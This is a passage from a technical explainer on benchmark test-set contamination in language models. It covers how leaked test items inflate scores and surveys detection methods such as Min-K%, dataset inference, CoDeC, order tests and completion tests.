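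They attribute this to forgetting. To test this, they put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then continued with new text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, the model was no more accurate on questions that had appeared 144 times than on questions that had never appeared. But when they continued by training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage on the repeated questions shrank without disappearing. They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

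It is less clear whether forgetting is ever complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same fading, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five Chinchillas. Two studies agree that early exposure matters least but disagree about which timing matters most. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of clean and contaminated models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. A set of 1-billion-parameter runs confined the planted text to one part of training. The final model retained nothing when the text appeared only in the first quarter, and retained the most when it appeared only in the last. Bordt and colleagues found that copies spread evenly through training left the strongest trace, stronger than copies near the end.

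### Choosing an answer and writing one out

How much leakage raises a score also depends on the test's format. If the tank problem is multiple choice with four options, a model that has trained on it only needs to give "20" a slightly higher probability than the other three. If the test instead asks for a worked solution, a model that can't do the arithmetic has to reproduce dozens of memorised tokens correctly.

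Scores on tests with short answers are therefore easy to inflate. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy in 100 billion tokens of training data raised accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, two multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge, and on PopQA, which asks for short factual answers. In models trained on 500 billion tokens, the gains grew more slowly as the number of copies rose.

The gain can also depend on the form of the leaked item. Wei and colleagues added questions from WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, to the training data in one format and then tested the models in another. The models were less accurate on these questions than on ones they had never seen. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions also failed to answer the originals. This seems to contradict the fine-tuning studies described earlier, in which rewritten or translated items raised scores on the original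 test. The results probably differ because fine-tuning uses a small set of examples at the very end of training, while pretraining scatters the leaked items through a huge amount of other text.

For worked solutions, the main evidence comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, a retitled version of the paper cited earlier for the effect of a single copy. They trained separate models of 34 million to 344 million parameters with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained with none, but at around 100 copies it jumped to near its ceiling.

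The single-copy effect appeared in a different measure, the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the reference solutions. The researchers fitted a curve to the losses of the clean models:

$$L(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used for training, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below the clean $E$. If the curve holds that far out, one copy of the test lowers the loss more than unlimited training on clean text would. Yet the same models solved hardly any more problems, so a detector that uses probabilities could correctly flag exposure in a model whose score is not inflated.

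A hundred copies is also a much larger share of the training data than it sounds. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and the largest model was trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. They would make up 0.0005% of the 27 trillion tokens used to train Soofi S. The jump near 100 copies was found in these particular models and is not a safety threshold for others.

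To check whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the test problems in one version and only the numbers in another. The gains vanished on both versions, and no model they report scored above 0.04%. The contaminated models had gained only by reciting leaked solutions. But the clean models scored no higher on the changed problems, so they had almost no mathematical ability for the leaked solutions to improve. A larger model that already solves half of MATH might learn something from those solutions that helps it solve other problems.

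#### Why random sampling removes the gain

Randomness in how a model picks its tokens, which the temperature setting controls, can easily disrupt recitation. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. If a model that has memorised a solution has a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it will recite a full 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time.

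Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. With 1,000 copies of the test set in the training data, accuracy at temperature 1 was about one fortieth of accuracy at temperature 0, and no better than that of the clean models. When trained with 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

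Sampling at temperature 1 may therefore remove some of the score inflation on tests with long solutions. It does little on multiple-choice tests scored by comparing probabilities, because the model doesn't have to write out a solution. It also might not work on a strong model, which could remember the key idea of a solution and work out the rest.

### What post-training brings back

A few copies of a test set early in a long pretraining run may not be harmless, although the results on forgetting suggest they are. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) give evidence for this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They started from four published base models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pretraining each one on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets mixed into the first 2 billion. They also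 trained a second copy of each model without the test sets.

The contaminated models' scores rose sharply just after exposure and then fell. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the gap between contaminated and clean models was close to zero. The researchers then gave both versions the same clean post-training on the practice portions of the benchmarks, using supervised fine-tuning in one set of runs and GRPO in the other. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. After post-training, the gap returned. It was above 2 points in all but one comparison and reached 4 points in the smallest model.

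Any single gap of 2 to 4 points is small enough that it could easily be chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and for two models scoring around 60%, the researchers' formula gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points on the gap. The formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions, which probably makes the margin too wide. It also ignores variation between training runs, which makes the margin too narrow. The result is believable mainly because nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

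The researchers also used two related tests that they had not planted, GSMPlus (altered GSM8K problems) for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. Supervised fine-tuning increased the contaminated models' advantage on the leaked tests but not on the related ones. GRPO increased it on both, though by less on the related tests. In the formula, fine-tuning raised $g$, and reinforcement learning raised both $g$ and $h$.

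The two methods differed more as the models got larger. With fine-tuning, the advantage on GSM8K increasingly exceeded the advantage on GSMPlus, while with GRPO that gap shrank until the advantage on GSMPlus was larger.

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into real ability. The HumanEval result supports this, because that test was written independently of MBPP. GSMPlus is weaker evidence, since a model that has partly memorized a GSM8K problem may also do better on an altered version. The researchers also suspect that part of the benefit came from formatting the planted items with exactly the same prompt as the evaluation.

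Schaeffer and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. When they fine-tuned their contaminated models on the practice portion of MATH, the loss on the test improved for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test but got worse for those trained on more than 10. The models that got worse had improved at new problems but forgotten memorised ones, and in such small models the forgetting outweighed the learning. The two studies can both be right, because a model that recites whole solutions has more memorised material to forget than one that saw only five copies. The studies also used different measures. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, while the other study measured the gap in accuracy from a clean twin.

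In all these runs, the leak happened before post-training. When test items are in the post-training data, the effect on scores depends even more on the training method. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that exposure during supervised fine-tuning easily inflated scores. Using benchmark questions instead of clean tasks for reinforcement learning made no significant difference, at least over a short run. Developers now run reinforcement learning for much longer, so the second result may not hold for their models.

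### Training on the test deliberately

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, openly tested how much a developer could gain by cheating. They built a family of French and English models at the French research institute Inria, then made a variant called Garlic by mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, they varied the share of test material in the mix. The model needed 16% to match the overall level of Qwen-2-7B, a stronger model of similar size. The final stage covered 100 billion tokens, so 16% is about 16 billion tokens of test questions, repeated many times. Larger shares brought smaller and smaller improvements, and even at 75% the model was only moderately ahead of its competitors. Above that, it had memorised the questions so literally that a slight change in prompt format made its scores collapse.

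Godey and colleagues think that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorising the tests completely. The 16% figure is the dose that one model needed to catch up with one particular rival, but smaller doses can also raise a score.

Garlic's gains also depended on model size. Compared with the versions not trained on the test sets, average scores rose by 0.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3 points for the 8-billion one and 15 points for the 24-billion one. On MMLU, the 8-billion model went from 52.0% to 64.9% and the 24-billion one from 52.2% to 79.8%. The averages cover different tests at each size, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the finding that larger models retain more of what they train on.

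Leakage also raised the score on a test that the researchers had left out. With a 16% share, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on CareQA, a medical exam, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, while its scores on three other tests changed by less than two points. The model may have learned medical facts or the habit of answering multiple-choice questions from the leaked benchmarks, either of which would help on CareQA. A good score on one clean test in a related field therefore does not prove that the suspicious score is sound.

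Few developers would train on this much test material by accident, but ordinary data filtering can make leaked questions a larger share of the training data. Many developers use a classifier to select the best web pages for training. Godey and colleagues tested four of these classifiers by hiding 35 benchmark questions among nearly 100,000 web documents. The classifier used for OLMo 2 ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would keep all of those questions, making them about 20 times as common in the training data. Developers also tend to save their most heavily filtered data for the end of pretraining, when exposure to test questions has a greater effect on the finished model.

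### From small models to large ones

None of these experiments used a model close in size to today's leading open-weight models. Schaeffer and colleagues stopped at 344 million parameters because they trained a separate model for every dose, and they trained only one model per combination. Training separate models allows clean comparisons, but models this small can hardly do mathematics. In a strong model, recall and reasoning would interact, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe this.

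A larger model retains more from each leaked copy of a test question, but a larger body of training text dilutes the copies. When Bordt and colleagues increased both together at the Chinchilla ratio, they found no steady trend in how much the copies raised scores. Testing the largest models would have taken too much compute, so they estimated forgetting from weight decay. This routine part of training repeatedly shrinks a model's parameters, which reduces the influence of older data. By this estimate, Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only data from early in training.

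The continued-pretraining experiments have a different weakness, which is that Kocyigit and Yildirim began with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models whose developers had not published the training data. Either model might already have been trained on GSM8K. If so, the "clean" twin was not clean, and the experiment measured the effect of five extra copies. They also used a small, constant learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the parameters) to imitate the end of pretraining. An item that appears halfway through a full run might have a different effect.

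Post-training has also grown. Rufus-Air's supervised fine-tuning used 9 million examples, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim fine-tuned only on each benchmark's own practice questions. Fine-tuning on those questions is close to the best way to restore a model's recall of test items from earlier training. A broader mix might restore less recall, or it might itself contain the test items.

### When the dose is unknown

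The evaluator of a downloaded model usually knows neither how many items leaked nor how often the model trained on them. If someone has documented the leaked share, the evaluator can at least calculate the most that leakage could have added to the score. Suppose that 10% of a test leaked and the model scored 80%. Even if the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak, it would still have scored at least 70%. This assumes that leakage did not help on the other questions ($h = 0$), which is true for some kinds of leakage but was clearly false in the experiments with rewritten MuSR mysteries. If the leaked share is unknown, it could be the whole test, and leakage could then account for the entire score.

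The likely route into the training data is a better guide to the size of the gain. A few copies scattered through the early part of a very long pretraining run probably add close to zero points to the base model's score and perhaps 2 to 4 points after post-training. Those figures are only rough because they come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Items that leaked into fine-tuning data or the last stage of pretraining can realistically add 10 to 20 points, and the 24-billion-parameter Garlic model gained more than 27 points on MMLU.

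An evaluator should therefore neither assume that the inflation is zero nor subtract a standard amount. If two models differ by 3 points on an old public benchmark and either could have trained on it, leakage alone could account for the difference. A 30-point lead is harder to explain that way, because one model would need to have seen the test heavily or late in training, and the other much less. The evaluator should still check whether the leading model's fine-tuning data could have included the test before relying on a lead that large.

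## Detectors that use the probabilities a model gives to test items

When dates and documents don't rule out exposure, an evaluator can look for signs of it in the model itself. Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it trains on, so leaked test questions should get higher probabilities than they otherwise would. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can read these probabilities for any text. But predictable text gets high probabilities even if the model never trained on it. Every detector of this type therefore needs something to compare the probabilities with, and most failures come from a poor comparison.

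### Token probability and loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The table gives invented probabilities for five words of the tank problem, "removes 15 litres a minute", with each word treated as one token.

| Model | removes | 15 | litres | a | minute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not trained on the problem | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
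| Has trained on the problem | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The number 15 is the hardest word to predict, because many other numbers would fit. Exposure therefore has the most room to make a difference there. The loss in the last column is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

An evaluator who had both a clean and a contaminated version of the model could compare their losses, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. A downloaded model comes without a clean version, so a loss of 0.99 may mean that the model trained on the problem or just that the problem has predictable wording. Researchers call the task of deciding between these explanations membership inference.

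### Min-K%

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, a score that reduces the influence of predictable words by ignoring them. It is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability, and that a seen text contains fewer. The evaluator takes the logarithm of each token's probability, keeps the lowest $k$ per cent and averages them.

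Shi and colleagues set $k$ to 20, which in the five-word example leaves only the word "15". Exposure raises its log probability from −3.91 to −2.30, a change of 1.61, while the average over all five words changes by only 0.32.

Min-K% requires only token probabilities. The score alone is not enough to test the null hypothesis that the text was not in the training data, because nobody knows in advance what an unseen problem of this kind would score. The evaluator has to set a threshold using clean controls, which are similar items the model is known not to have seen. The assumption most likely to fail is that the controls are as predictable as the test items.

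To evaluate the score, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia articles about events. Of these, 394 cover events from 2023 onwards, which older models cannot have seen, and 394 are much older articles, which those models had probably trained on. Across five models, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

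Researchers have proposed many variations since. Min-K%++ normalises each token's log probability before averaging, and *Gap-K%* (2026) adds another score to the family.

### What a text-only classifier can do

WikiMIA's two groups of articles differ in the events, people and technologies they cover as well as in exposure, so a program without access to the model could separate many of them by vocabulary. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the old articles with Wikipedia text that the Pythia models, a family with public training data, had never trained on. Min-K% still separated this text from the 2023 articles with an AUC of 0.7, although the models had seen neither group. When the researchers compared seen and unseen Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

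Evaluators can routinely check for this with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained to separate the two groups from their text alone. If the classifier succeeds, a detector that separates the same groups may be responding to the text rather than to exposure. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) applied this check to published evaluations and concluded that their results could not be trusted.

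WikiMIA fails the check badly. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, trained a classifier only on features of the text, such as character sequences, length and punctuation, without any output from the audited model. On WikiMIA, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of about 0.86. On the training and held-out portions of the Pile, the public corpus behind the Pythia models, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance level, so a comparison like the Pile's is a fair test of a detector.

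In fair trials, membership inference on single texts has mostly failed. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods on Pile-trained models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. The researchers gave two reasons: the models pass over a huge corpus only a few times, so each text leaves little trace, and seen and unseen texts can be so alike that the boundary between them is fuzzy.

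Stronger methods help somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to estimate how probable a text should be to a model that trained on it and to one that didn't. Even so, the AUC was below 0.7 in practical settings, and an outsider who doesn't know a model's training data can't build suitable reference models.

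Code seems to be an exception. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports Min-K% AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.55 on web pages and biomedical papers, but 0.74 to 0.83 on GitHub files. Part of the higher AUC on GitHub files may come from differences in the text of seen and unseen files. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), the loss reached an AUC of 0.81 on GitHub files, and a baseline that used only the text reached 0.79. The loss probably carried some real signal too, since at a strict threshold it identified 37% of the seen files and the baseline identified none.

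The organisers of a 2026 competition tried to remove such differences by keeping only code files that a classifier based on word counts had put in the wrong group (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*). On these files, loss and Min-K% reached AUCs of about 0.6 for the model StarCoder2-3B. The winning entry, which also used the model's internal activations, reached 0.77.

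This is encouraging for open-weight models, because anyone can read their activations. But keeping only the files that a classifier mislabelled may have reversed the word cues without removing them. Reversing that classifier's answers would label every remaining file correctly, and an entry developed on labelled files from the same selection could have learned to do that.

### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues propose dataset inference in place of single-item detection. It tests whether a whole set of texts was in the training data, because a signal too weak to identify one item may still be detectable across a thousand.

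Suppose that the university group behind the tank problem had written 2,000 problems, published a random 1,000 and kept the rest private. An evaluator who suspects that a model trained on the published problems would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the published problems at random into halves A and B, and do the same with the private ones.
2. For every problem in the two A halves, compute a range of scores from the model's probabilities, including the loss, Min-K% and the loss relative to how well the text compresses.
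3. Fit a linear model that uses these scores to predict whether a problem is published or private.
4. Apply that linear model to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the published problems look more like training data than the private ones.

The third step is included because no single score works on every kind of text. The fourth step uses fresh problems so that chance patterns in the A halves cannot produce a detection.

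The method needs token probabilities and a comparison set. Under the null hypothesis, the model did not train on the published problems, and any difference between the sets is due to chance. Maini and colleagues count a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which is lenient because about one unexposed model in ten would fall below that threshold even under ideal conditions. In their tests, the method distinguished the training and held-out portions of every Pile subset using about 1,000 texts. When they compared two held-out sets, every p-value was above 0.5.

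The assumption most likely to fail is that the comparison set is unseen and comes from the same distribution as the suspect set. The private problems satisfy it because the group chose them at random, but few benchmark creators have kept such a set.

Many benchmarks have a train split for practice and a test split for scoring. The train split can be a poor comparison set for detecting leakage of the test split, because developers often train on train splits openly and the model may already have seen it. If the model trained on both splits, the difference between the probabilities it gives them could disappear, and the method would miss the leak. The benchmark's creators may also have written or selected the two splits differently, which can produce a difference without any leak.

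### Comparison text written by a model

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the missing comparison set. The evaluator cuts the suspect dataset into short snippets and fine-tunes a small language model, the generator, on some of them. The evaluator then splits each remaining snippet into a beginning and an ending, and the generator writes a new ending for every beginning. The audited model cannot have trained on these new endings, so they can be compared with the real ones, which may have been in its training data.

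However, machine-written endings differ from real ones in style, and that alone can change the probabilities a model gives them. The method therefore trains two classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones, one using only the text and the other also using scores from the audited model's probabilities. The null hypothesis is that adding these scores does not improve the classification. If a t-test rejects this, the evaluator takes the result as evidence that the model was trained on the real endings.

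The method needs the correction to avoid false positives. When the researchers left it out, the method flagged both a dataset that the model had trained on and one that it had not, each with a p-value below 0.001. With the correction, the p-value for the unseen dataset rose to 1.0, while the p-value for the other stayed below 0.001.

This approach requires token probabilities from the audited model and the means to fine-tune a generator. The suspect dataset must also contain enough text to teach the generator to write convincing endings. This is a problem for benchmarks, which may have only a few hundred short questions.

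### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, needs no separate comparison set because it measures each item twice. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) base the method on the observation that examples usually help a model predict similar text. If another problem from the same benchmark comes before the tank problem, a model not trained on the benchmark can pick up the format, vocabulary and style. A model trained on the benchmark already has this information, and the extra text may disrupt its recall.

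For each item $x$, the evaluator computes the average log probability of its tokens with another item in front and subtracts the average without it, which gives $\Delta(x)$. The CoDeC score is the share of items that become less probable:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0]$$

If the extra problem lowers the probability of 430 out of 500 problems, the score is 86%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence of it, and those in between as ambiguous. CoDeC needs only token probabilities. It assumes that an extra item would help a model that had not trained on the dataset, but it has no formal null hypothesis and gives no p-value.

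The evidence for CoDeC is good. In tests on 13 models with known training data, ranging from 410 million to 56 billion parameters, it separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for loss and 78.5% for Min-K%. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, the CoDeC scores rose above 90% each time. Fine-tuning on altered MMLU text also raised the score on the original, so CoDeC can detect close variants that word-overlap filters miss. As few as 100 items gave stable scores.

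The 99.9% figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because the seen and unseen datasets contained different kinds of text. Most of the seen datasets were samples of large collections such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while the unseen datasets included benchmarks, newly digitised books, a system log and an internal chat channel. As with WikiMIA, some of the separation may have come from these differences rather than from whether the model had seen the text. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because they measured the same dataset before and after exposure.

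Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since related data can also raise the score. An unseen dataset with highly varied items can score up to 60%, because one item gives little help in predicting another. Larger models tend to score lower.

The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B had a CoDeC score above 99% on every dataset. Its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at predicting plain text, and its confidence fell even when the added context was an exact copy of the item. The researchers therefore recommend running CoDeC on several models with the same dataset and looking for outliers.

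### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to the same benchmark shuffled. The two versions differ only in the order of their items. A model that trained on the benchmark file may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability.

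Suppose the university group had put its 500 problems into random order before publishing them. To a model that never trained on the file, the published order is no different from any other. The evaluator joins the problems in that order, computes the log probability of the whole sequence, and repeats this for 99 random shuffles. If the model is unexposed, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. With $m$ shuffles, of which $b$ get a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is

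$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

This limits false positives without any clean controls. Every shuffle contains the same questions, so difficulty, style, age and subject can't explain why a model gives one order a higher probability.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that splits the file into blocks, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and combines the differences in a t-test. This version can produce much smaller p-values with the same amount of computation, but its guarantee is only approximate.

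To find out how often a test set must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text with ten test sets mixed in. The test failed to detect all three test sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, and easily detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. In further runs, it became reliable when a test set appeared about four times.

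In the same models, the order of a whole file reveals much more than its individual items do. Braun cites published results for test sets that appeared once or twice in the training data, in which loss, Min-K% and several similar scores all had AUCs within a few points of 0.5. Braun also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise items from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but it found no reliable signal even with 50 copies in the training data. The order test detected those 50 copies with a p-value so small that the computer returned zero.

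#### Exposure that leaves no order to detect

The order test works only if the model trained on adjacent items in their published order. Shuffling the examples before fine-tuning, which is common practice, removes that pattern, and so does storing each question as a separate document. If the tank problem reached the training data through a forum thread, the model never saw the problems before and after it in the file. Oren and colleagues accept that their test covers only verbatim copies of a dataset. The test would probably have missed the reworded and translated GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data.

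The test would therefore miss many leaks into post-training data, even though leaks at that stage can raise scores the most. Trying more shuffles doesn't help, because the evaluator doesn't know which order the developer used and there are far too many possible orders to try.

The guarantee against false positives also depends on the published order being arbitrary. If the creators sorted the file by topic, numbered the questions or put near-duplicates together, a model that never trained on the file may still assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of MMLU's subject files. They excluded the files for which the test flagged a model known not to have trained on MMLU. Benchmark creators could prevent the problem by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

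Oren and colleagues also ran the test on four models widely used at the time, including LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of verbatim leakage. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral on an easy science test. They considered this result borderline because they had run so many tests.

### Three methods on models with known training data

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) compared dataset inference, its post-hoc version and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, under conditions closer to those of a real audit. Each evaluation used one method to determine whether one model had trained on one split of a dataset. Of 335 evaluations, 201 were correct (60%). The table totals the results by method and counts ambiguous CoDeC scores as wrong.

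| Data and models | Dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of the Pile, Pythia models | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, OLMo 2 models | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical exams, medical models | 18 of 28 | Not run | 11 of 28 |
| Fine-tuning and alignment data, Polish models | 47 of 66 | Not run | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

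These totals depend on the mix of seen and unseen data. Of the 15 evaluations behind post-hoc dataset inference's excellent result in the second row, 12 involved unseen data, so a method that always reported no training would have got 12 right. Many evaluations also share a model or a dataset, so the 335 results are not independent. The researchers used default settings throughout, and careful tuning might have improved some of the results.

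#### False positives from dataset inference

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, whose held-out text properly matches its training text. It produced no false positives and four false negatives, all on web pages.

On real benchmarks, the method had to compare one split with the other. OLMo 2 had trained on the train split of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method flagged all three train splits for all three sizes of the model, so six of its nine detections were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that this happened because the train and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. The three correct detections on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that the method works, because it might have flagged that split even if OLMo 2 had not trained on it.

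The method also missed real exposure. It detected none of the seven medical models that had trained on questions from the MedQA-USMLE exam. On a second medical exam, MedMCQA, it detected four of seven.

#### Too little text for the post-hoc version

With 2,000 documents from each Pile subset, post-hoc dataset inference detected none of the 16 cases in which a model had trained on the data. It also wrongly flagged unseen text from the Hacker News forum for all four models. The generator had too little text to learn from, and its endings were easy to recognise. On web pages, the text-only classifier distinguished real endings from synthetic ones with an AUC of about 0.88.

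The researchers then repeated the test with synthetic text from generators trained on nearly all of each subset. The text-only AUC on web pages fell to about 0.55, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, with no false positives. The method can work, but it lacks power at the size of a normal benchmark. They could not run it on the GSM8K test split, which was too small.

#### Why CoDeC cannot separate two splits of a benchmark

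CoDeC flagged every Pile sample as contaminated, including those the models had never seen. The unseen portion of the European Parliament text scored between 96% and 98%, slightly higher than the portion the models had trained on. This happens because two splits of one dataset share a format, vocabulary and style. Once a model has learned these from one split, an extra example from the other gives it little new information.

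An evaluator can't conclude from a high score that a test split leaked, because training only on the GSM8K train split, which is normal practice, could also produce a high score on the test split.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. All three OLMo 2 models had been trained on the GSM8K train split, but their CoDeC scores on it were 86% at 1 billion parameters, 56% at 7 billion and 17% at 13 billion, low enough for the largest model to pass as clean. Zarzecki and colleagues still consider CoDeC useful for comparing many models on one dataset, and each run took only about three and a half minutes.

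#### Models with undisclosed training data

Zarzecki and colleagues also ran dataset inference and CoDeC on the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families, whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data. Dataset inference flagged every family except Gemma 3 on the GSM8K train split. Gemma 3 also had consistently lower CoDeC scores, and the researchers infer that it was probably not trained on that split.

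The agreement between the two methods makes this more plausible, but nobody outside Google can check it, and both methods missed known training elsewhere in the study. The flags on Qwen and Llama are no more certain, given the false positives on OLMo 2. These results concern the train split, so they don't show whether the test questions leaked.

### What each result refers to

A detector's result applies only to the unit it tests, which may be a single item, a split, a whole dataset or a family of similar data.

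| Method | Unit | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or Min-K% | Item | The item is more predictable than the clean controls, because of exposure or its wording | Exposure to the item, especially a few copies in pretraining |
| Dataset inference | Split | The model trained on items from the split, if the comparison set is unseen and well matched | Exposure too weak to detect, or exposure to both the split and the comparison set |
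| Post-hoc dataset inference | Dataset large enough to train a generator | The model trained on the dataset, if the synthetic text is convincing | Almost any exposure, if the dataset is the size of a normal benchmark |
| CoDeC | Family of similar data | The model has learned the patterns of this kind of data, perhaps from the train split or related text | Exposure to the dataset, especially in a large model |
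| Order test | Dataset in its published order | The model trained on at least part of the file in that order, if the order was arbitrary | Shuffled, reworded or single-item exposure, or fewer than about four verbatim copies |

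## Detectors that ask a model to recite the test

A model that trained on a test question can sometimes write out the rest of it when an evaluator supplies only the beginning. Checking for this requires no token probabilities, and anyone can read the output. But a model can also complete some questions it has never seen because the ending is obvious, and it may recite nothing from a test it did train on.

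### How a completion test works

The evaluator cuts each question after a fixed share of its words, usually 40, 60 or 80%. The model receives the first part as raw text, without the chat template (the markers that usually surround a user's message), so that it continues the text instead of replying to it. It decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. The evaluator then compares the continuation with the missing words.

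Exact match counts a success only if the continuation begins with all the missing words. ROUGE-L is more lenient. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If $L$ is the length of that series, and both texts have $n$ words, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{L}{n}$$

Evaluators often flag a question when this score reaches 0.75.

Suppose the evaluator cuts the tank problem at 40%, after "A pump removes 15 litres". The missing 15 words are "a minute while a hose adds 3. After how many minutes is the tank empty?" Nothing in the first part suggests a hose or the number 3. A model that had never seen the problem might write "a minute. How many minutes will it take to empty the tank?" This guess shares seven words with the original, in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is about 0.5. A model that recited the original but wrote 5 instead of 3 would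 fail exact match and still have a ROUGE-L of 0.93.

With a cut at 80%, the first part ends at "After how many", and the model has to supply only "minutes is the tank empty?" It could easily produce those five words without having seen the problem, so even an exact match would be weak evidence of leakage.

### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 benchmark

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran completion tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. One test used the opening of a problem, "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and solved it. Llama 3.1 8B instead generated a multiple-choice question about divisors.

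The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the problem. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and the AMC is another American mathematics competition. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after all three models.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
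| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
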